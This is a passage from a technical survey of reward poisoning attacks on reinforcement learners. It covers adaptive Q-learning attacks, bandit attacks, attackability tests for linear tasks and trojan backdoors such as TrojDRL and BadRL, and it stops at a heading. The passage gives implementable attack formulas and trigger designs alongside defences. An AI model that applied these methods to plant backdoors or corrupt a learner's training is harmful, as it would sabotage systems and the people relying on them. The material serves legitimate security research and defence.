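Δ1 is closer to the truth because it also rules out temporary reversals. An attacker could raise both rewards for a long time and then start lowering the better action's reward. If ε = 0.1, the learner tries the worse action in only one step out of 20, so the worse action's Q-value stays high for a while after the better action's has begun to fall. A rough calculation for small learning rates suggests that a Δ of about 0.04 is enough to reverse the ranking temporarily, and the attacker can repeat this indefinitely.

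### Why fixed attacks can be slow

The attack behind Δ3 is non-adaptive, meaning each reward change depends only on the state, the action and the next state. An adaptive attack also uses the learner's current Q-table. The number of steps the non-adaptive attack needs is guaranteed to grow no faster than the fifth power of the covering number, which is the number of steps the learner may need to try every action in every state. The covering number can grow exponentially with the number of states.

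Zhang and colleagues show this with a chain of five states. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal at the right-hand end gives a reward of 1. The learner starts next to the goal and would normally learn to move right everywhere. The attacker wants it to move right in every state except the leftmost, where it should move left and bump into the wall.

False rewards at the left end have no effect until the learner gets there, and a fixed attack cannot reward the learner for walking left, because the target policy requires it to walk right in the states on the way. The attacker has to wait for random exploration to take the learner there. With ε = 0.1, a learner that ranks "right" first moves left in 5% of steps. On average it needs 20 steps to get one state further from the goal, 400 more to reach the next state and another 7,620 to reach the left end, or about 8,000 in all.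 Each extra state in the chain multiplies the wait by about 19, and a larger Δ would do little to shorten it.

Slow exploration hinders Q-learning even without an attacker. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) describes a "combination lock" task, where a learner earns a reward only after choosing the right action many times in a row. A Q-table that starts at zero does not change until the learner earns that reward. With two actions and 20 choices, random guessing succeeds about once in a million attempts.

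### Steering the learner to one state at a time

The Fast Adaptive Attack of Zhang and colleagues leads the learner to each state where the attacker wants to change the learner's behaviour, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for the learner to get there on its own.

It relies on a routine called the greedy attack. Whenever the learner takes an action that the attacker wants, the routine adds just enough reward to lift that action above its rivals:

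δ = (best rival's Q-value − the entry the learner would otherwise store + a small margin) ÷ α

Here α is the learning rate. If the entry is already high enough, δ is zero. When the learner takes an unwanted action, a similar formula lowers the reward enough to bring that action's value below the wanted one's. If the learner never explored at random, |A| − 1 visits to a state would be enough to settle its choice there, where |A| is the number of actions.

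The attacker ranks the target states by their distance from the start and begins with the farthest. On the chain, it first rewards moves to the left until the learner reaches the left end, where it teaches the learner to keep moving left. It then teaches the learner to move right in the next state, and works back towards the goal. The learner keeps each action it has been taught while the attacker teaches the next. The order matters because if the attacker first taught the learner to move right in the second state from the left, the learner could reach the left end only through a random move.

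Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected cost is at most

k · |S| · |A| · H/(1 − ε) + |A|/(1 − ε) · (|A|/ε)^k · D

where k is the number of target states, |S| the number of states, H the maximum length of an attempt and D the longest expected travel time between two states when the learner heads straight for its destination apart from random moves. In grid-like worlds, D grows no faster than the square of the number of states. The bound is exponential in k, however. With two actions and ε = 0.1, each additional target state multiplies the second term by 20. The guarantee of polynomial speed therefore holds only if k grows no faster than the logarithm of |S|.

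The attack also needs a larger cap Δ. The proof assumes that no reward change δ ever reaches the cap, and Zhang and colleagues write Δ4 for the smallest cap at which this holds. They have no formula for Δ4, but it may be high, because closing a difference in one step takes a change equal to that difference divided by the learning rate α. A difference of 0.14 takes a change of about 0.16 if α is 0.9, but 14 if α is 0.01. An attack that begins late in training, when learning rates have shrunk, therefore needs much larger changes or many more steps.

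Finally, the attacker needs the learner's Q-table and learning rate at every step. Someone who has broken into the training computer might have both, but someone who can only influence the rewards would not.

### The experiments

On the five-state chain, moving right at the left end is worth about 0.385 and moving left about 0.247. Δ1 and Δ2 are both 0.0069, Δ3 is 0.132, and Δ4, found by simulation, is 1. The learner used ε = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and a constant learning rate of 0.9. A constant rate violates the theorem's conditions, but a shrinking rate isn't necessary on a chain without randomness. Zhang and colleagues ran each attack 1,000 times, with 100,000 steps per run.

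| Attack | Δ | Average steps off target, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack behind Δ3 | 0.2 | 9,430 |
| Fast Adaptive Attack | 1 | 30.4 |
| Fast Adaptive Attack, refined by a learning algorithm | 1 | 13 |

The adaptive attacks had a cap five times as large, but this explains little of the difference, because the best fixed attacks improved only slightly when Δ rose. The 9,430 steps are also close to the roughly 8,000 the learner takes to wander to the left end.

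The refined attack treats the choice of δ as a reinforcement learning problem. The attacker's state includes the learner's Q-table, its action is δ, and it receives a penalty for as long as the table is off target. Zhang and colleagues solved this problem with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, which they trained for 5,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. An attack that succeeds in 13 steps therefore requires up to five million steps of training against a copy of the learner.

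At Δ = 0.1, which is below Δ3, every attack still kept its cost far below 100,000. Feasibility requires the target policy to last forever, which a run of this length cannot show. At this cap, the adaptive attacks lost their advantage over the fixed ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested how attack cost grows with the number of states, using chains of 3 to 12 states and Δ = 2. It grew roughly exponentially for the best fixed attack and linearly for the adaptive attacks. The polynomial bound is therefore pessimistic, at least for chains.

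Further tests used two chains and a 100-cell grid with two target policies. TD3 without the hand-designed attack as a starting point did not achieve all the target actions in any of the four tests, probably because it failed to find target states that the learner seldom visits. On the harder grid target, the Fast Adaptive Attack took about 1,000 steps and the refined version about 500. The farthest target state lay in the middle of the attacker's intended path, so the rule of starting with that state was inefficient.

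The paper has one experiment with a deep learner, a DQN, which uses a neural network instead of a Q-table. Its task was CartPole, in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright and earns a reward of 1 per step. The attack started after the network had learned to balance the pole for the full 200 steps. Subtracting 1.1 from every reward makes each step worth -0.1, so the best policy is to let the pole fall quickly. An attack trained with TD3 ruined the policy much faster than this constant subtraction. However, Zhang and colleagues froze all but the last layer of the victim's network to make the attacker's problem manageable, so the test was much simpler than attacking a robot that learns from camera images.

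Xu and colleagues doubt that attacks designed for tables will work on deep learners during training. The attacker's optimisation problem grows with the number of states and actions, which is infinite for a robot, and the attacker may need more computing power than the learner. Their attacks replace the true reward with a fixed false one and assume only that the learner is good at maximising the reward it receives. These attacks harmed DQN, PPO and SAC, three widely used algorithms, while altering a small fraction of the steps and without access to the learner's network. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports similar success in teaching learners policies chosen by the attacker.

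These attacks do not use the learner's Q-values either, so fixed attacks are not always slow. They are slow when the attacker wants the learner to take a particular action in a state it rarely visits. An attacker who only wants the robot to perform badly does not have this problem.

### Large reward gaps as a defence

Because Δ1 grows with the gap between the best action and the runner-up, Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that good and bad actions differ widely in value. This helps if the attacker's Δ is fixed, for example at the largest error that interference can cause in a sensor. Multiplying every reward by ten makes all the thresholds ten times as large. But an attacker who edits the stored rewards can make the changes ten times as large too.

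The usual form of reward shaping, which keeps the best policy the same, moves all the Q-values in a state by the same amount, so it does not widen the gaps between them. To widen a gap relative to the scale of the rewards, a designer has to change what the task rewards, for example by penalising near misses.

Fast control weakens this defence. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that when each action lasts a short time h, the gaps between Q-values shrink in proportion to h. A wrong movement that lasts a thirtieth of a second usually does little harm, because the robot can correct it in the next step.

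Suppose the cup robot can release a cup now and earn a reward of 1, or wait one step and then release it. With γ = 0.9, waiting lowers the return from 1 to 0.9, a gap of 0.1, so Δ1 is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. If the robot acts ten times as often, the discount per step rises to about 0.99 and the gap shrinks to about 0.01. Δ1 then falls to about 0.00005, because both the gap and 1 − γ are about ten times smaller.

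A known way to adapt Q-learning to fast control is to learn the difference between an action's value and the state's value, divided by the time step h. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) proves that this quantity approaches a limit as h shrinks, which makes learning more stable. This method doesn't protect against poisoning, because dividing by h magnifies a false reward as much as it magnifies the gap between actions' values. Grouping movements helps more, because a bad decision lasts longer and does more damage, which widens the gap. Wang and colleagues' robots carry out 30 movements per second and choose 30 at a time, so each decision covers about a second.

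The smallest gap in a task, which sets Δ1, may also come from a harmless choice, such as whether the robot waits a thirtieth of a second. Letting go of a cup over the edge of the shelf cannot be undone, so its gap remains large however often the robot acts. A designer who wants to guard against such actions should look at Δ2 for the dangerous target policy, although the factor 1 − γ makes Δ2 small too.

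### From reward changes to success labels

If the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, Q-values can differ by at most 1, so Δ1 and Δ2 are at most ½(1 − γ), or 0.05 for γ = 0.9. Flipping a label changes the reward by 1, so the safety guarantees never cover an attacker who can flip labels at will.

Δ3, however, never exceeds ½(1 + γ), which is less than 1. The attack behind Δ3 can change the reward at every step by any amount up to Δ, but a label flip can happen only at the end of an attempt and must leave a legal label. The bound therefore does not guarantee that an attacker who can flip labels can force any target policy.

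For the robot holding a cup over the shelf's edge, letting go is worth 0 and moving inward is worth 0.9, so Δ3 is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. With Δ = 0.86, the construction by Zhang and colleagues adds 0.45 to the reward for dropping the cup and subtracts 0.45 from the reward for moving inward. An attacker who can only flip labels can't make either change, because 0.45 is not a label and moving inward doesn't end the attempt. This attacker can still redirect the robot by marking every drop as a success.

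For other targets, no substitute exists. Suppose a shorter and a longer route lead to the same final position, and the attacker controls a classifier that receives only the final image. If the classifier reports success, the shorter route has the higher value because its reward arrives sooner. If it always reports failure, both routes have a value of 0. If it accepts some share of the attempts, both values scale equally, so the longer route never has the higher value. Huang and Zhu likewise note that an attacker who can falsify rewards only in some states may be unable to enforce the target policy. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* proves that some targets are also unreachable when an attacker can alter every reward but must keep each one within a fixed range.

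A single flipped success label can require a much larger Δ than a small change at every step to have the same effect on the value of the starting state. A five-minute attempt by one of Wang and colleagues' robots takes about 300 decisions. With rewards discounted at each decision, a false success at the end adds about 0.41 to the value of the starting state, and so does adding 0.002 to every reward. The flip would count as an attack with Δ = 1, and the steady bias as one with Δ = 0.002.

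An attacker who can write any number into the training records is not limited to the valid labels, 0 and 1. The design of the learner can limit the damage. Wang and colleagues' value network represents only values from −0.1 to 1.1, so a false reward of 5 could distort the estimates for the last movements of an attempt, but the value passed back to earlier movements would be at most 1.1. Checking that every stored reward is 0 or 1 would catch the false reward.

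The reasoning behind the thresholds still applies if Δ becomes a rate. Suppose the attacker flips each label with a fixed probability of at most p, which may depend on how the attempt ended but not on the learner's progress. The average reward at the end of an attempt then shifts by at most p. An attempt ends only once, so no Q-value moves by more than p, and the factor 1/(1 − γ) disappears. The best action stays the best as long as 2p is less than the gap. For the robot at the shelf's edge, this guarantees safety for flip rates below 45%. The attack succeeds above 47%, when p exceeds 0.9 × (1 − p), so this guarantee is much tighter than Δ2.

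The flip rate p must hold separately for each kind of ending. An attacker who flips 1% of all labels may be flipping every label for one rare kind of failure, in which case p is 1 for that failure.

Random errors do far less harm. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic graders for language models, gives the rule that random errors multiply the learning signal by 1 minus the false-success rate minus the false-failure rate. If both rates are 5%, a grip that succeeds in 90% of attempts appears to succeed in 86%, and one that succeeds in 60% appears to succeed in 59%. The gap shrinks by a tenth, but the better grip still ranks higher. A policy can learn to trigger errors only if they depend on what it does, so an attacker who can flip only a few labels would do more harm by using every flip on one recognisable behaviour than by flipping labels at random.

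## Why some tasks cannot be poisoned cheaply

Small reward changes can add up to a large total if the attacker has to keep making them for as long as the learner trains. Researchers therefore study how the total change grows with the number of episodes, T, where an episode is one attempt at the task. If the total is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than T, the attacker changes almost nothing late in training. The online attack by Rakhsha and colleagues keeps the total sublinear by altering only the rewards for actions the attacker doesn't want the learner to take.

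The table compares four growth rates, with all constants set to 1.

| Total change grows as | 10,000 episodes | 1,000,000 episodes | Average per episode at 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log T | 9.2 | 13.8 | 0.000014 |
| √T | 100 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| T^(3/4) | 1,000 | 31,600 | 0.032 |
| T | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

The first three rates are sublinear. For some combinations of task and target policy, no attack achieves any of them.

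### The one-state case

A bandit is a task with a single state, in which the learner repeatedly picks one of K actions, called arms, and receives a random reward. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who sees each choice and changes the reward before the learner receives it.

An attacker who knew every arm's average reward could easily make the target arm look best. Whenever the learner picked another arm, the attacker would lower the reward by slightly more than that arm's average lead over the target. A good learner would then pick the other arms only about log T times in T rounds. Raising the target arm's rewards would also make it look best, but the attacker would have to change the reward in almost every round.

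The attacker in this paper does not know the averages and has to estimate them. Each time the learner picks a non-target arm, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep

that arm's observed average ≤ the target arm's observed average − 2β

where β is an allowance for statistical error that shrinks as the learner picks the target arm more often. Against a learner that explores with probability proportional to 1/t in round t, the cost grows as log T multiplied by the sum of the arms' leads over the target, plus a smaller term for noise. In a simulation with two arms whose averages differed by 0.1, the learner picked the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds. Without the attack, it did so in 6.

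Jun and colleagues also attacked UCB, an algorithm that adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average reward and picks the arm with the highest total. Over ten million rounds, the learner picked the better arm only twice. The attacker makes a very large cut to that arm's reward early on, which lowers its average so much that the learner doesn't try it again for a long time. If the attacker knows the number of rounds, T, in advance, the total change to the rewards grows only as √(log T). *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) also reaches this rate and proves a lower bound close to it.

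Such a large reduction is possible only if rewards have no lower limit. With one state, however, the attack can succeed even with a limit. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the attacker can report 0 for every other arm, and the target arm will look best as long as its own average is above 0. With several states, an action the attacker doesn't want can lead to a state with high rewards, and the attacker may be unable to cancel those rewards.

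### When false rewards must stay within the legal range

*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* proves this with a small example. Suppose a robot works at two stations, A and B, and each episode has two steps. At each step, the robot either stays or moves to the other station. The average rewards are:

| | Stay | Move |
|---|---|---|
| At A | 0.25 | 1 |
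| At B | 0.6 | 1 |

The attacker wants the robot to stay where it is. The attacker may change a reward only when the robot chooses to move, which keeps the total amount of poisoning sublinear. The false reward must lie between 0 and 1.

A robot that starts at A and stays there for both steps earns 0.5. If it moves to B and then stays there, the attacker can cut the reward for moving to 0 but cannot change the 0.6 for staying at B, because staying is the target action. The robot therefore always earns more by moving to B than by staying at A.

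An attacker willing to keep altering rewards indefinitely could still succeed. Raising the reward for staying at A from 0.25 to 0.31 makes two stays worth 0.62, but it requires adding 0.12 in every episode that starts at A, so the total alteration grows linearly with the number of those episodes.

The example also depends on some episodes starting at B. If every episode started at A, an obedient robot would never reach B. The attacker could then cut the reward for staying at B to 0.2 and would change a reward only when the robot disobeyed. The paper's first rule forbids this because it protects the target action in every state, including states that the target policy never reaches.

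Altering the robot's actions does not work on its own either. Suppose the attacker can replace "move" with "stay" before the command takes effect. A robot that tries to leave A in the first step and stays in the second then earns 0.25 twice, the same as an obedient robot. If the attacker lets the move go ahead, the robot earns 1.6, so disobedience is no worse than obedience in either case.

The attack works if the attacker both replaces each unwanted action with the target action and reports a reward of 0. A robot that tries to leave A then earns 0 and 0.25, less than the 0.5 for obeying. This attack requires no knowledge of the task. Against any learner whose regret grows as √T, the total contamination it needs, C, also grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors. No attack can succeed against every such learner with contamination that grows more slowly, because one known algorithm has a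 regret of order √T + C². If C grows more slowly than √T, then C² grows more slowly than T, and the learner still performs nearly as well as the best policy.

The bound on how much tampering the combined attack needs is divided by the smallest average reward of any target action, which the paper assumes is above 0. This assumption fails for a robot that gets a reward only at the end of a successful attempt. In the middle of an attempt, the robot earns 0 and reaches the same next state whether or not it chooses the target action, so it has no reason to prefer that action, and the attacker would have to keep replacing its commands.

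If rewards are not limited to a legal range, the attacker can succeed by changing rewards alone. The paper's attacker estimates the average rewards but not the transitions, so it uses a penalty large enough for the worst case. With accurate estimates, the reported reward for leaving A in the first step would be slightly below −0.5. Moving to B and then staying there would earn less than 0.1, so the robot would stay at A.

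### A test for linear tasks

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give a test for whether a sublinear attack exists for a given task and target policy. It applies to linear MDPs, in which d numbers, the features φ(s, a), describe each state-action pair. The average reward at step h is a weighted sum of the features, φ(s, a)·θ_h, and the next-state probabilities are also a weighted sum, with the features as weights. Together, these properties make Q-values linear in the features. A tabular task is the special case in which each state-action pair has its own feature.

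The attacker looks for false reward weights θ†_h that give the target policy π† the largest possible lead, ε, at every step h and in every state s that π† visits. There are three constraints:

- Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + ε for every other action a. Under the false rewards, the target action must lead every rival by at least ε.
- φ(s, π†(s))·θ†_h = φ(s, π†(s))·θ_h. The reward for the target action must stay as it was, so the attacker pays nothing when the learner obeys.
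- ‖θ†_h‖ ≤ √d. The false weights must not be too large.

As in Ma and colleagues' attack on stored data, fixing the target policy makes the problem convex, so standard software can solve it when there are finitely many states and actions. The task is attackable for this target if the largest achievable lead, ε*, is above 0, and "intrinsically robust" otherwise.

Suppose a robot chooses between a light, a medium and a firm grip, with average rewards of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and uses a model in which reward is linear in force. The features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). To make the medium grip best, the attacker must keep its reward at 0.6 and push both others below 0.6. But in this model the medium grip's reward is always the average of the other two, so at best all three tie and ε* is 0. The firm grip is a feasible target, because cutting the light grip's reward to 0 lowers the medium grip's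 modeled reward to 0.2 and leaves the firm grip ahead at 0.4.

*When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (2021) had already shown that such links between arms protect some bandits from attack. The drawback is that this robot cannot learn that a medium grip is best, whether its rewards are poisoned or accurate.

For the two stations, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues report an ε* of −0.1, which is 0.5 minus 0.6. This figure assumes that false rewards stay between 0 and 1. The third constraint alone would allow a reward of −1 for moving, and staying would then lead by at least 0.9. They note that other limits on the false rewards can replace the third constraint, so whether the attack can succeed depends on which limit the real system enforces.

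### Why the sign of ε* decides

If ε* is positive, the attacker reports the false rewards whenever the learner takes a non-target action or enters a state that the target policy never visits. The learner then faces a fixed false task in which the target policy is best. Each departure from that policy lowers the learner's expected reward by at least ε*, so the number of departures is at most its regret divided by ε*. Each departure requires only a limited amount of tampering, so if the regret is sublinear, the total tampering is too.

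To prove the other direction, it is enough to show that one learner resists sublinear attacks. The proof uses LSVI-UCB, which fits linear Q-values to its records and adds a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose a sublinear attack made this learner follow the target policy in almost every episode. The number of records of target actions would grow in proportion to T, while the total falsification grew more slowly, so the average error per record would fall to zero. The learner's estimates for target actions would then approach the true values, as the second constraint requires. Because the learner keeps choosing those actions, it must also estimate their values to be at least as high as those of the alternatives. Its weights would therefore yield a solution with ε of at least 0, which is impossible if ε* is negative. A separate argument covers ε* = 0, where the target policy can only tie with the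 alternatives.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues describe LSVI-UCB as a standard algorithm, but their proof uses a modified version. It replaces the original's constant penalty on large weights with one that grows with the square root of the number of episodes, to keep the weights small enough for the third constraint. The modified algorithm's regret is still sublinear, at order T^(3/4).

"Attackable" is a stronger verdict than "robust". It means that an attacker can succeed with little tampering against every learner with sublinear regret, while "robust" means only that at least one such learner resists. In the three-grip task, a learner that keeps a separate average for each grip also has sublinear regret, but an attacker can teach it the medium grip with little tampering by reporting low rewards for the light one.

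### Attacking without knowing the task

A black-box attack in the same paper has two stages. In the first, which lasts T₁ episodes, the attacker finds a direction in feature space that favours the target actions. It uses this direction to set false rewards, which it corrects as it learns where actions lead. Once it is confident that the target policy looks best, it freezes the false rewards. The learner then mostly follows the target policy while the attacker records the true rewards.

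In the second stage, the attacker uses these records to estimate how heavily it must penalise the other actions. It applies a fixed penalty to them and leaves the target actions alone, apart from a limited correction for the false rewards of the first stage. The total cost is at most of order

H·T₁ + d^(3/2) · H^(5/2) · S · (√(T·T₁) + T/√T₁)

where H is the number of steps per episode and S the number of states. A long first stage is expensive, while a short one leaves the attacker with poor estimates. With T₁ = √T, both terms in the brackets equal T^(3/4), so the cost is of order T^(3/4).

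This result assumes a particular type of optimistic learner that builds a model of the task. Every action must keep the learner within a set of states that the attacker has chosen, and the data must cover the features well. The theorem also assumes that both stages succeed with a sufficient margin, that a suitable correction exists, and that the learner's regret stays limited after the switch between stages. If either stage fails, the algorithm returns "non-attackable", but a different attack might still work.

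The bound is also very loose for tasks of ordinary size. With 10 features, 10 steps and 20 states, the factor in front of T^(3/4) is 200,000. An attacker who changed every reward by the maximum of 1 would change the rewards by a total of 10 per episode. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound, averaged over episodes, falls below 10 only after about 10¹⁷ episodes.

### Tests on simulated robots

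Simulated robots rarely have a linear description. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues therefore use CTRL, a method that trains neural networks to produce features in which rewards and transitions are approximately linear. They tested three tasks:

- Half-Cheetah, a legged robot that should run forwards. The attacker wants it to run backwards.
- MountainCar, a car that should rock back and forth until it can climb the hill on the right. The attacker wants it to climb the one on the left.
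- Pendulum, which the learner should balance upright. The attacker wants it held at 90 degrees to the right.

For each task, the researchers collected 100 learned representations that the test classed as vulnerable and 100 that it classed as robust. They ran the white-box attack on each for up to 20,000 episodes and checked whether the total change levelled off and whether the learner showed the target behaviour. The table gives the share of representations for which the outcome matched the test's prediction.

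| Task | Vulnerable: cost levelled off | Vulnerable: target behaviour learned | Robust: cost did not level off | Robust: target behaviour not learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The predictions were good, though better for vulnerable representations than for robust ones. In 7% to 12% of the robust cases, the learner adopted the target behaviour anyway. This is consistent with the theorem, which only rules out attacks that succeed with little poisoning.

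Both measures are cruder than the theory. To judge the cost, the researchers fitted a straight line to the first 500 episodes and checked whether later totals mostly fell below it. An attack whose cost per episode halved and then stayed constant would pass, even though its total cost would still grow linearly. The behaviour measure counts an attack on Half-Cheetah as successful if the average speed is negative, whereas the theorem concerns the exact action in every state the target policy visits.

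### Whether the verdict belongs to the task

CTRL involves randomness, so each run produces a different set of features. The researchers reran it, stopping some runs early and tuning settings by hand, until they had both vulnerable and robust instances of Half-Cheetah. A verdict of vulnerable or robust therefore applies to a target policy and a particular set of features, not to Half-Cheetah as a whole.

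The paper is inconsistent about whether the test's result applies to the original, non-linear task. Its theoretical part says the result may not hold there, while its conclusion says the test accurately predicts attacks on the original environments. The experiments support only the claim that the test predicts what happens to a learner that uses the representation the researchers tested.

A representation might also resist poisoning because its features are too limited to express the policy an attacker wants to teach, as with the three grips. Stopping CTRL early could produce such features. Comparing how well unpoisoned learners perform on robust and vulnerable representations would show whether the robust ones also limit ordinary learning.

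A further experiment tested which errors matter most by adding noise to the parameters of artificial linear tasks. With strong noise in the rewards, the verdict stayed the same in at least 98% of clear cases but in only 60% of cases with ε* between −0.1 and 0.1. Noise in the transitions changed no verdicts. Noise in the features, which CTRL has to learn, often reversed the verdict even at low levels.

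The test is most useful to a robot's owner when the features are fixed and there are only a few dangerous behaviours to check. Each target policy needs its own calculation, unless several policies visit the same states. If the network's features keep changing during training, an early result may no longer apply at the end.

### Targeted attacks on deep learners

In *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Singh (2025) assume that an efficient learner takes near-optimal actions for most of its training, and they look for false rewards that exploit this. They do not ask whether a task is attackable.

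An earlier version, *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the details. The attacker replaces the true reward R(s, a) with

R(s, a) − Δ · d(a, π†(s))

where d is the distance between the learner's action and the target action, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the actions are discrete, d is 0 for the target action and 1 for any other. The attacker needs only the target policy and a value for Δ, and doesn't have to know the task or the learning algorithm.

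The guarantee rests on two numbers. With probability at least 1 − p, the learner's actions are on average within a distance δ of the best ones. If the target policy is best under the false rewards and the learner can master that false task, then:

- the average distance from the target actions is at most δ + p
- no single reward changes by more than Δ
- the total change over T steps is at most (δ + p) · T · Δ

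The last bound is sublinear only if δ and p shrink as training gets longer. If they stay at a combined 5%, the attacker may need up to 5% of the maximum corruption for as long as training continues.

The guarantee also assumes that the obstacle in the two-station example is absent. In that example, staying at A becomes the better choice only if the penalty for moving exceeds 1.1, which pushes the reward for moving below −0.1. The attack works if the learner accepts such a reward and fails if rewards must stay between 0 and 1. "Universal" therefore describes the range of learners and tasks the attack can be tried on, and does not mean that the attack can reach every target under every limit.

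The experiments trained a DQN variant on MountainCar for 240,000 steps and TD3 on HalfCheetah for 600,000. The target policies were random, mediocre or expert. With a large enough Δ, the learners' actions came close to the target actions in every case. When Δ was too small, the attack sometimes had almost no effect, probably because the target policy was not the best one under the false rewards. Raising Δ did not always raise the total change to the rewards, because the learner departed from the target policy less often, though each departure required a larger change.

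A second set of tests capped the total change to the rewards. Each change could be as large as 3 in MountainCar and 50 in HalfCheetah. Standard MountainCar gives a reward of −1 per step, so a change of 3 is three times the size of the true reward. An attack that also rewarded target actions reached the cap early, and the learner then began to correct itself using the true rewards. The attack that only penalised other actions took longer to reach the cap. Even after it did, the learner seldom tried those actions, so it was slow to learn that their rewards had returned to normal.

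## Hidden triggers planted through rewards

A trojan attack confines a poisoned robot's bad behaviour to moments when a chosen trigger appears, such as a sticker in the camera's view. Testers who don't know the trigger see a robot that works, whereas a robot that dropped every cup would fail its first test.

The attacker therefore has two aims: the policy must obey the trigger, and it must behave normally otherwise. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, one of the first demonstrations of such an attack on a deep reinforcement learner, write them as conditions on the total reward:

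- Without the trigger, the trojaned policy earns almost as much as a normally trained one.
- With the trigger, the trojaned policy earns as little as possible.
- A normally trained policy earns about the same with or without the trigger.

The last condition separates a trojan from an ordinary weakness. If the sticker covered the lens, any robot would drop the cup, so the failure would not come from poisoned training. Most later papers replace the low reward in the second condition with a target action, and measure the attack success rate by how often the policy takes that action.

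Rewards can train both normal and triggered behaviour because the learner treats a shelf with a sticker and the same shelf without one as different states, each with its own best action. The attacker adds the trigger to a few training records and, in those records, gives the target action a high reward and every other action a low one. All the other records keep their true rewards, so the robot still learns its job. Because a single network learns both behaviours, too many altered records or too large a false reward can spoil the normal one.

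### TrojDRL and the Atari games

Kiourti and colleagues used six Atari games as tasks. Their trigger was a 3 × 3 pixel patch in the upper left corner of the screen. They attacked an actor-critic learner, which favours actions with a high advantage, meaning a value above the state's average.

The stronger attacker can change actions as well as observations and rewards. In half of the triggered states, it forces the target action and sets the reward to +1. In the other half, it forces some other action and sets the reward to −1. The penalties are necessary because if the reward were +1 in every triggered state, the critic would assign a high value to the state itself and the target action would have no advantage.

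A weaker attacker does not change the learner's actions. It shows the trigger and sets the reward to +1 if the learner chooses the target action and −1 if it does not. An untargeted version of the attack forces random actions in triggered states and rewards all of them, so the policy learns to act at random when the patch is present.

The targeted attacks worked after altering as few as 20,000 of 80 million training states, a poisoning rate of 0.025%. The policies then took the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the patch was present. For the game Breakout, Kiourti and colleagues also counted the average number of steps before the player lost a life:

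| Policy | Patch present | Patch absent |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted, actions changed | 24 | 660 |
| Targeted, actions left alone | 26 | 621 |
| Untargeted | 20 | 741 |
| Normally trained | 723 | 613 |

The ball takes about 20 steps to come back to the paddle, so a trojaned player typically misses the next ball. The differences in the right-hand column mean little, because the counts vary widely from one life to the next. Untargeted attacks and attacks with smaller patches required altering more states.

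### BadRL picks the states that matter

TrojDRL inserts its trigger at regular intervals, including at moments when no action makes much difference. Cui, Han and colleagues, in *BadRL*, spend the attack budget on influential states instead. They define a state's attack value as

Q*(s, best action) − Q*(s, target action)

which is the future reward that the learner would lose by obeying. The attacker keeps a list of the attack values seen so far and alters a state only if its value ranks near the top. BadRL also computes a separate trigger pattern for the states it attacks, chosen so that learning the trigger and learning the game push the network's parameters in similar directions. Ordinary training is then less likely to erase the trojan.

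BadRL altered 0.003% of the training steps in Pong and Breakout and 0.002% in Qbert and Space Invaders, and its attack success rate was 100% in all four games. At the same poisoning rates, TrojDRL reached 99% in Pong but only 16% to 35% in the other three. When the trigger was absent, policies poisoned by BadRL kept at least 94% of normal performance.

The attacker needs extra knowledge to achieve this low rate. To estimate Q*, it needs unlimited practice in a simulator of the victim's task. Cui and colleagues call their attacker black-box because it does not know the learning algorithm, but tuning the trigger also requires gradients from the victim's policy network. The attack is less successful when the attacker cannot change actions.

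### Why a fixed bonus can fail

TrojDRL and BadRL both use a fixed reward, +c for the target action and −c for any other. The robot weighs this reward against all the rewards it expects later.

Suppose a robot arm has just lifted a tray. If it holds on, it gets a reward of 0 in this step and 1 in every later step, for a discounted return of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 with γ = 0.9. If it lets go, the attempt ends and it gets no reward. The attacker wants the arm to let go whenever it sees a red sticker, and uses c = 1.

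Letting go in front of the sticker now earns 1, and nothing follows. Holding on costs 1, but the later rewards are still true and still worth 9, so the total is 8. The robot holds on and ignores the sticker. In general, a fixed bonus works only if

2c > γ · (value of the state after the best other action − value of the state after the target action)

Here c must exceed 4.5. With γ = 0.99 it must exceed 49.5, although no true reward is larger than 1.

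A larger c creates a different problem, because it can change the robot's normal behaviour. The conference version of *SleeperNets*, by Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, shows this with a task that has a fast and a slow route. A policy that obeys the trigger collects c in every triggered state, so if a share β of the states is triggered, each extra step adds βc on average. Delaying a final reward R by one step therefore increases the expected return if βc > (1 − γ)R. With β = 0.5%, c = 40 and γ = 0.99, the robot gains by delaying the end of any task whose final reward is below 20.

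In their tests on a simulated racing car, TrojDRL with c = 5 preserved 96% of the car's normal performance, but the trigger worked only 18% of the time. Raising c to 10 made the trigger work 73% of the time but cut performance to 27% of normal. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *UNIDOOR*, tried a range of fixed rewards on 38 trojan designs in six tasks and found no value that worked for all of them. Their own attack monitors both normal performance and the response to the trigger during training, and adjusts the reward accordingly.

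### SleeperNets subtracts the future

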